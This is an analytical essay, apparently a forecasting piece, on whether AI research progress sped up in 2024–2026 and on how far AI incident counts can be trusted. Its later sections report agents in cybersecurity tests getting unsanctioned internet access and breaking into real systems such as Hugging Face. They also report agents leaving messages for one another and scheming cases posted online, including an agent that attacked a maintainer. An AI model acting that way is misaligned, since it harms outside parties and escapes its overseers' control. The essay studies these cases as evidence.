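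Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of office job an AI can take over, but it doesn't count against a speed-up in 2024, because a constant factor wouldn't change the growth rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, which is more relevant to whether progress sped up. This finding covers only four months at one company, but it suggests that the faster rate might not carry over to ordinary research work.

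### Whether the faster pace would last

Ge and colleagues accept that progress was fast after 2024 but question whether it will continue. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, grows fastest at an inflection point and then levels off. METR had considered an S-curve and placed the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's 15 frontier models up to November 2025 and placed the inflection in the past, at 6 June 2025.

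Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, which come mostly from the few newest models, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the comparison didn't test either curve on new data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

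Their main proposal multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the ability of the base model, R is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Well before its inflection, an S-curve grows almost like e^x, so a product of k of them grows like e^(kx). Each time one levels off, the growth rate falls, and after the last one the product is flat. A run of new technologies can therefore look like one long exponential, which ends if new technologies stop arriving. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

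In this account, 2024 is a regime change because the arrival of reasoning models adds a new source of growth. The account differs from Epoch AI's straight-line trends mainly in its forecast.

Models released since then are strong evidence against the single S-curve. This curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection, so METR's estimates of 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July imply a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the original tasks, though its error bar extended down to 109. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached 719 minutes on METR's enlarged suite. The change of suite can't explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on both.

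The product of two S-curves is harder to test because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Epoch AI's data run to 1 September, 84 days after the last record, Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 on 9 June. That gap does not establish a plateau, because gaps of 96 and 104 days occurred in the winter of 2024–25 and the faster trend continued after both. The score was also still inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval.

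Later evidence favours continued growth. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly, and Newsroom America's summary describes some of them as still improving exponentially. Ge and colleagues' model does allow some further growth after June 2026. Reasoning was then halfway up its curve, so its contribution could still almost double the horizon, which corresponds to about 5 ECI points. A frontier score well above 167 would be hard to reconcile with their forecast.

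A related argument is that reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost. A developer can increase the computing power spent on it tenfold and add only 9% to the training total if it starts at 1% of that total, but the same increase starting from half makes the total 5.5 times as large. Progress should therefore fall back towards its old pace once reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the budget. It may have reached that point quickly. In notes to its data, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning for o3 at about 10% of the computing power used in initial training, while a slide from xAI's Grok 4 launch three months later implied 100%.

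If this were the whole explanation, the ECI should have slowed after the summer of 2025, but it didn't. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Counting the 84 days without a record lowers the second figure to 11.7, still nearly twice the old rate. Anthropic's own index sped up again after October 2025, by a factor of 1.9 according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

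A more recent slowdown would not be visible yet. If the pace had dropped back to 6 points a year on the day Claude Fable 5 came out, the frontier would have stayed inside Epoch AI's prediction interval until about the end of December 2026.

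## Claude Mythos and the speed-up measured at Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders first saw the speed-up in Anthropic's own index with a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. The model's AECI score was about 5.8 points above a straight line through Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of the trend.

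Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about 1.0 point above the same trend line. That gap equals less than a month of progress and is within the old trend's error bars.

### Why the jump looked like a step

Size is the simplest explanation for both results. Opus had been Anthropic's largest family of models until Mythos. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Moving to a much bigger model produces a one-time gain, and repeating that gain requires another leap in size. Meanwhile, the company's smaller models can stay on the old trend, as Opus 4.7 did.

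Todd also considered that the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic, which had been lagging on the public ECI, had caught up. Anthropic traced the jump to particular research advances that its staff had made without much help from AI. None of these explanations implies that progress would be faster the following year.

Opus 4.7 was good evidence that whatever caused Mythos Preview's jump in capability had not affected all of Anthropic's models, but it was very weak evidence about whether Mythos would speed up later research. A new model takes months to plan and train, so even if Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos for some weeks before the announcement, any effect would have appeared only in later models.

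METR's time-horizon estimates couldn't show how large the jump was because they become unreliable above 16 hours. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, so a single doubling would have put Mythos Preview well past that limit.

### What the slope ratio measures

Anthropic uses a slope ratio to watch for acceleration. It picks a model, fits one line to the scores before that model and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first. In April it reported the ratio for two choices of model.

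| Model chosen as the break | Slope before (AECI points a year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model more than doubled the ratio, because the later line was based on only two or three models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, so an error of one point in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.4. When Anthropic later scored Claude Mythos 5.1, the range around the estimate was more than ten points wide.

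Even with perfect scores, a one-time jump could be mistaken for a change in slope because it also raises the ratio. Suppose an index gains 13.6 points a year, except for a single jump of 5.8 points two months after the chosen model. Just after the jump, the slope from that model to the newest one is 48 points a year, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio falls to 1.4 a year after the chosen model and 1.1 after three years. If the rate had doubled, the ratio would settle at 2.

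### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to make models). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR had access to data on unreleased models but not unrestricted access to the models themselves.

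METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest would mean almost no speed-up, so the finding depends more on the choice of analysis than the 95% interval suggests. Overall, METR judged progress to be "around twice" as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

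When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own series could be the better guide. The public ECI somewhat supports the lower figure, since its frontier rose no faster between August 2025 and June 2026 than in the year before.

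METR compared the past year with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline was already a fast period for the industry as a whole, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the previous acceleration to April 2024. If Anthropic had shared fully in that earlier speed-up of about 1.85 times, it would now be progressing at 3.5 times its pace before 2024.

Anthropic may not have shared in the 2024 acceleration. In a LessWrong thread started in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued, after METR's report came out, that the acceleration was OpenAI's. On this account, OpenAI's models began improving faster, overtook the others and became the frontier, while Anthropic's showed no visible change in pace until late 2025. In that case each company has roughly doubled its pace once, at different times, and nobody has reached 3.5 times the old rate.

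### Step or slope change

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who had seen only Anthropic's public models could still argue in November that Mythos was a one-time step, though he had always doubted it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If the old rate had resumed after Mythos Preview, later flagship models would have stayed about 5.8 points above the old trend line. With the unreleased models included, Anthropic's scores keep rising further above that line. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9.

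Those two numbers differ only slightly, and a step alone would account for much of either. A jump of 5.8 points halfway through a year, with no change in the underlying rate, produces a ratio of roughly 1.4 to 1.6, depending on how the analyst fits the line. The bottom of METR's interval is 1.5, so the ratio alone doesn't quite exclude a step. The case for a slope change therefore depends on the few models since Mythos Preview.

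Those models are also not fully independent of one another. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. He takes each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. If so, each pair provides less information than two independent models would, since any luck in the underlying training run would affect both scores.

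dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways to see which patterns it could support. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points well. If he let the slope change ten weeks after Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it, the figure was 1.69. He judged these fits by eye from a published chart, and they don't establish that his version is better than METR's single bend. They do show that the data allow a step and a slope change together, with a smaller slope change than METR's headline figure.

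The readings differ in what they predict. METR's steeper line rises about 29 points a year, which puts the old rate at about 15.

| Reading of the AECI series | Rate from now on (points a year) | Gain in the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| A step at Mythos and nothing else | 15 | 8 |
| A step, then a slope 1.63 times the old one | 25 | 12 |
| A slope 1.9 times the old one | 29 | 15 |

A step with no slope change is the least likely of the three, given the unreleased models. The other two are too close to distinguish with the present data.

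In its August risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead. This small gain doesn't help distinguish a one-off step from a steeper slope, because a steeper slope would also produce steady gains rather than repeated jumps, and 1.5 points is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Mowshowitz also suspects that the index understated the capability of Model 2, which Anthropic built for its own use and which did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of substituting for its researchers.

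### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that if the 80% figure is right, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times the old rate. At 1.9 times the old rate, the extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. This estimate led them to bring their forecasts forward.

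METR applied the 80% only to the present. It thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI had raised the pace to only 1.2 times the old rate by May 2026. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate throughout the year, other causes added 0.7 times the old rate in May but only 0.2 times in November. It is unclear why they would have faded just as AI's contribution grew.

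dprkay suggests a way round the coincidence. Progress may have run at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The error bars are wide enough to make such a curve look like a straight line. This would suit an explanation based on AI, because its help should grow as the models improve, but it would also mean that the doubled pace has a very short record.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This removes the most obvious rival explanation for a change in slope, but several others remain.

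Hiring is one possible explanation for the acceleration. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already hiring quickly before October 2025, so the baseline rate includes the effect of a growing staff. Hiring can explain the acceleration only if the number or quality of researchers began to grow faster than before.

The delayed arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning is a harder explanation to dismiss. nostalgebraist observes that Anthropic's change in late 2025 looked much like OpenAI's in 2024, a sudden doubling of the slope with fairly straight lines on either side. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because agents were not yet good enough. If the same new training method reached Anthropic a year later, that could explain its acceleration without any contribution from AI doing research.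 It would also explain why the change began before AI could do much research, and why the ratio is smaller when METR includes other companies. But it conflicts with METR's judgement that AI was now the main cause, which METR reached after seeing internal data that nostalgebraist had not.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and the rest from an increase in research effort. He concludes that research labour can speed up progress even when the supply of computing power doesn't grow faster, though a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later.

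### How much help researchers would need

If AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. Compute has kept growing at its old pace, so to double overall progress the algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, then

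speed-up in algorithms = √(increase in labour)

and a two- to threefold speed-up requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff report about twelvefold.

The agreement between those figures is less reassuring than it looks. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering them accurately. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about a fortyfold increase in labour. If that is right, a twelvefold increase would raise the pace to only about one and a half times the old rate, and other causes would have to explain much of the measured acceleration.

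Merged code also gives a measure of productivity that doesn't rely on self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Under Cotra's formula, a doubling would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. Kwa's figure is a minimum and covers only help with coding, but it is well below the tenfold increase that Cotra's account requires.

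### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can check parts of the 1.9 figure because METR published the chart, but they can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on missing material. Bot Mutiny lists the main omissions: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

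METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. dprkay quotes a passage in which one Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation described only as "redacted non-AI factor". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR considered and rejected a rival cause they have thought of.

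Anthropic's public account of the speed-up left out details that were in its private report. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

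METR's judgement deserves some weight because the people who made it saw the evidence and had no direct stake in the answer, though they were not perfectly independent. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had an unconflicted colleague review that person's work. METR also recognised that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The 80% figure is expert testimony, and should shift a reader's view less than a published measurement would.

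### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily.

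Gemini 4 Argon scored above Google's trend, as Mythos Preview had scored above Anthropic's. Google attributed this to more computing power and more organisational investment. The release schedule also made the gain look larger. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on the company's own index, against 30 for Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash class. The two were released more than seven months apart, and a Flash model had reached 41 in the meantime. Argon also only matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so part of the jump was Google catching up.

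The two companies' findings can both be true. Anthropic may have found better uses for AI in research, Google may have sped up earlier, or Anthropic may still have been absorbing a training method that Google already had. But Google's finding counts against the idea that any leading company whose AI writes most of its code will double its pace. How strongly depends on the smallest acceleration Google's index could have detected. If the index could easily miss a speed-up of 1.3 times, Google may still have sped up by that much despite the finding of "no significant acceleration".

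Within weeks, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This doesn't strictly contradict the report. AI could be doing a large share of the work while overall progress continues at its old rate, if ideas are also getting harder to find. He may also have meant gains that came after the report's data ended. But an interview remark with no figure is weaker evidence than an index, and a company's index is weaker evidence than an outside assessment of it.

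### Telling a lasting change from a temporary one

The most useful observations will be the AECI scores of Anthropic's next few flagship models, released or not. A forecast of 29 points a year pulls ahead of a forecast of 15 by about 7 points in six months, which is as large as the upper error bar on Mythos 5.1. Scores up to the spring of 2027 should therefore show whether the old rate has returned, unless Anthropic introduces another much larger class of model before then. In that case, analysts should compare models within each class as well as across the frontier.

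Anthropic's smaller Opus models offer a separate test. dprkay finds that the Opus line has recently been rising by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line at 27 to 29. At those rates Opus would soon catch up with Mythos, so one of the rates has to change. He suspects that Anthropic has been using Mythos to train Opus models, which would give them a one-time gain. If Opus slows down as it approaches Mythos, its recent pace was partly temporary. If Mythos models speed up instead, Anthropic's underlying rate of progress is probably still increasing.

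Other companies' results would help identify the cause. If AI agents doing research caused the acceleration, OpenAI and Google should speed up too as their agents reach the same level, and the ratio for all developers should rise from 1.4 towards Anthropic's figure. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its slope should fall back towards the industry's once it has caught up.

The explanations also differ in how the pace should respond to further AI help. Cotra argues that AI has to contribute more each month just to keep progress at double the old rate. If researchers' productivity stopped rising for half a year and the AECI kept climbing at 29 points a year, AI would probably not be the main cause of the speed-up. If both rose together, the case for AI as the main cause would be stronger. Anthropic could provide a more direct test by publishing its redacted estimates of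 algorithmic progress, even if only as a ratio to their 2025 value, because AI researchers would speed up progress by improving algorithms.

A slowdown in the index could reflect the limits of the tests rather than slower progress. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score near the maximum. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Before concluding that the acceleration was temporary, a forecaster should check that the newest models still fail a good share of the tests and that the slowdown also appears on tasks Anthropic added recently.

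## Why AI incident counts rise, and the agent break-ins of 2026

Researchers run capability tests on purpose, so they know which models they tested. An incident enters the record only if somebody notices it and makes it public. The expected count is therefore a product of four factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

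Only the second factor measures how risky each use is. Suppose the invented record of six incidents a year comes from 10 million hours of agent use, and the next year's record shows 30 incidents.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent use | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Incidents per million hours | 6 | 6 | None |
| Incidents that happen | 60 | 120 | × 2 |
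| Share that companies detect | 25% | 40% | × 1.6 |
| Share of those that they report | 40% | 62.5% | × 1.56 |
| Recorded incidents | 6 | 30 | × 5 |

A process that averages six incidents a year has about a 3 in a trillion chance of producing 30 or more in one year, so a forecaster would be right to conclude that the recorded rate has changed. But no factor had to more than double to produce this increase, and an hour of agent use is exactly as risky as before.

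Better detection and reporting can explain only part of a large rise in incident counts, because the share of incidents recorded can't exceed 100%. In the first year that share was 10%, so better detection and reporting could have multiplied the count by ten at most. By the second year it was 25%, and the most they could multiply the count by was four. Nearly all airliner crashes are already recorded, so a lasting rise in crashes means more flights or more danger per flight. Severe incidents that outsiders can see are therefore a better guide to risk than minor ones, although there are fewer of them.

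The incident count alone can't separate the four factors. Companies can log hours of use, and they can estimate detection by planting fake incidents and checking how many their monitors catch. An auditor could estimate reporting by comparing a company's internal incident log with what it published.

### What the incident trackers count

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and experts, and the OECD runs a separate monitor. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that such databases draw heavily or exclusively on news reports. This reliance favours novel, emotional or deadly incidents. Entries can also take months to appear.

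News coverage also depends on who announces an incident. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several AI-assisted attacks that attracted little notice. In one, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The details came from lesser-known security firms, and according to the essay, the case would probably have had more impact if Anthropic had announced it prominently. A tracker that relies on news reports would record more incidents if AI companies publicised more of them, even if no more occurred.

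The definition of an incident also leaves room for judgement. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). It classes an event that could plausibly lead to such harm as a "hazard" instead.

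The OECD monitor has two entries for one break-in by a Meta model, both dated 6 August 2026. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) includes an AI-written assessment that reports no actual damage but counts the attack itself as a harm, classified as "reputational". The assessment in *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), also AI-written, reports harm to property. A count of entries would therefore show two incidents of different kinds. Someone applying the definition more strictly might have classed the first as a hazard and left it out of the incident count.

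MIT's incident tracker is not an independent count, because it uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database. A rise in one will appear in the other. The findings that MIT highlights for 2021–2025 are mostly shares:

- Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year.
- Systems that generate images, video or voices came to account for about half of reported incidents.
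- The share that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell.
- No more than a few percent of any year's incidents happened before a system's release.

A category's share of incidents can fall even as its count rises. If the total goes from 100 to 300 while one category's share drops from 40% to 20%, that category has grown from 40 incidents to 60. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that trends in the data need checking against other evidence. The last finding matters most for the events of 2026, which happened inside companies' own tests, where very few earlier reports had come from.

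METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much narrower. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores each on how far the agent exceeded its remit and how much it deceived. METR took 18 of them from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied two anonymously. Thirteen concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. These proportions depend heavily on which company publishes the most detail. They also depend on which cases METR chose to include. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests but listed only the most interesting, and including them all would have nearly tripled the total.

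The list still had 44 entries in late August 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then four organisations had disclosed actual or attempted break-ins, and METR's breakdown of sources has no obvious category for these incidents. A count can stay flat simply because nobody has updated the list.

| Tracker | What it counts | What can move the count besides risk |
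|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reports from the public and experts | News interest, number of volunteers |
| OECD monitor | Events in the news that fit its definition | Duplicate entries, how the classifier reads "harm" |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports, sorted by type | The same as its source, plus classification errors |
| METR's list | Agents acting against their users' intentions | Which companies publish details, METR's selection and updates |

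None of these trackers routinely obtains the records that would show an incident's cause. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include agents' activity logs, details of the system and its tools, and, where possible, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. Without these records, a reader often can't tell that two entries have the same cause.

### The 698 cases on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to avoid the bias of news reports by searching the social network X for transcripts that users had posted. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop.

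The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and had an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model filtered these down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5, the threshold for clear evidence. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

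Most of the incidents were minor. Just under three quarters had the minimum score of 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code.

The last month had 319 incidents, 4.9 times as many as the 65 in the first month. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this increase with two measures of discussion.

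| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent scheming incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The comparison counts against the simplest version of the explanation that people were just talking more about misbehaving AI. If that were all, the three rows should have grown at about the same pace. Dividing by the growth in screened posts still leaves a 2.9-fold rise, and dividing by the growth in negative posts leaves a 3.9-fold rise. The scoring is also consistent, since one model applied the same rubric to every month. In a check on 52 posts, the model's agreement with a human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two human reviewers.

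But the comparison only partly controls for reporting, and it doesn't control for how much people used agents. If people used agents 2.9 times as much in February as in October, that would explain the rest of the rise even if agents schemed at the same rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list increased use of agents as a possible cause.

The number of screened posts is also a poor proxy for the number of people who post evidence. Fewer than one in 200 screened posts contained a credible case, so their growth mostly reflects vague complaints and weak evidence. The number of programmers who share screenshots of their agents' work may have grown much faster than the number of people who complain about AI. These programmers may also have learned to post better evidence. Because so many incidents received exactly the minimum score, slightly clearer screenshots could push many more over the threshold.

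The timing doesn't suggest a gradual change either. Subtracting the first and last months leaves 314 incidents for the roughly three months between them, while steady exponential growth would have produced about 420. Most of the rise came near the end. A popular new agent, a new model or a new habit of sharing screenshots could cause this pattern, and so could a real change in behaviour. The study's p-values, below one in a billion, rule out chance but don't distinguish between these explanations.

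A better control would be the number of posts that show agents doing ordinary work. If those posts had also grown about fivefold, the rate of scheming per use would seem unchanged. For now, the study is good evidence that scheming happens outside laboratories and that reports of it rose quickly, but weak evidence that agents became more likely to scheme.

### The break-ins disclosed from July to September 2026

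On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had gained access to the internet without permission and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test. Over the next two months other organisations disclosed that models had attacked, or tried to attack, real targets during tests.

Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these cases, supplies several of the dates below.

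| Case | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Before August | 5 August |
| OpenAI models in an outside company's test | Before August | 5 August |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | From 11 May | Early September |
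| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | September |
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems, a software library service | May | Mid-September |
| Google, three incidents | May | 18 September |

That makes 13 incidents disclosed in 60 days, after months when the public heard of hardly any. At least seven of the 13 had happened by the end of May. Sorting them by date of disclosure would show a sudden break in July, even though they occurred over at least seven months.

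Anthropic's first three incidents show how one disclosure leads to others. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company began on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two victims it had been able to reach by then had not noticed anything, so without OpenAI's disclosure the incidents might never have been found.

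The search had missed some transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic (2026) found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A search like this measures a trend better than news reports do, because it applies one method to old and new records, which keeps the share of incidents detected roughly constant. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and the earliest incident it found dates from January 2026. That hints at a real change around the turn of the year, though the change could be in the test environments rather than the models.

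According to Willison, Google knew about its three incidents in July but did not make them public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google's reason was that its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real. Anthropic disclosed an incident in which the model also stopped on its own. Two companies with the same incidents could therefore add different numbers to a public count.

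The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found its case through its own security monitoring while the test was still running. AISI says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour, so more old incidents may appear.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only 7–13 July. The activity on wikis and RubyGems began in May, before that window. OpenAI's own report also describes agents leaving one another messages in May and an alert on 27 June, when staff looked into the activity and decided not to stop the test. Incident counts can therefore miss activity that staff detected but did not recognise as an incident.

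### One fault, nine incidents

Nine of the 13 incidents happened in tests by one company, Irregular, which builds cybersecurity exercises for AI developers. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. Irregular described Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). OpenAI's case with Irregular also came from a misconfigured connection. Google's three incidents happened in an Irregular test too, but Willison's account doesn't establish that the fault was identical.

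Suppose a break-in is twice as likely if models have become more reckless than if they haven't. Nine independent break-ins would then give a Bayes factor of 2⁹, or 512. If a single fault caused all nine, the factor would stay close to 2, and treating them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

The nine cases count as roughly one piece of evidence about how often test environments leak, but as more than one about how models behave once they can reach real systems, because models from four developers each went on to attack a real target. To estimate how often models do this, a forecaster would also need to know how many runs had an open connection and ended without an attack. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are the wrong denominator because they include every run in which Claude could have had access, whether or not it did.

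AISI's test does have a usable denominator, because AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The difference between models is large, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, so one incident could set off others, as in a Hawkes process. AISI stresses that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The same three days add 19, 10 or 1 to a count, depending on the unit used.

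OpenAI's cases may overlap in a similar way. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was trained during the weeks when agents were using an improvised message board and getting online without permission. If models learned to look for such channels from those conditions, the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face cases have a common origin.

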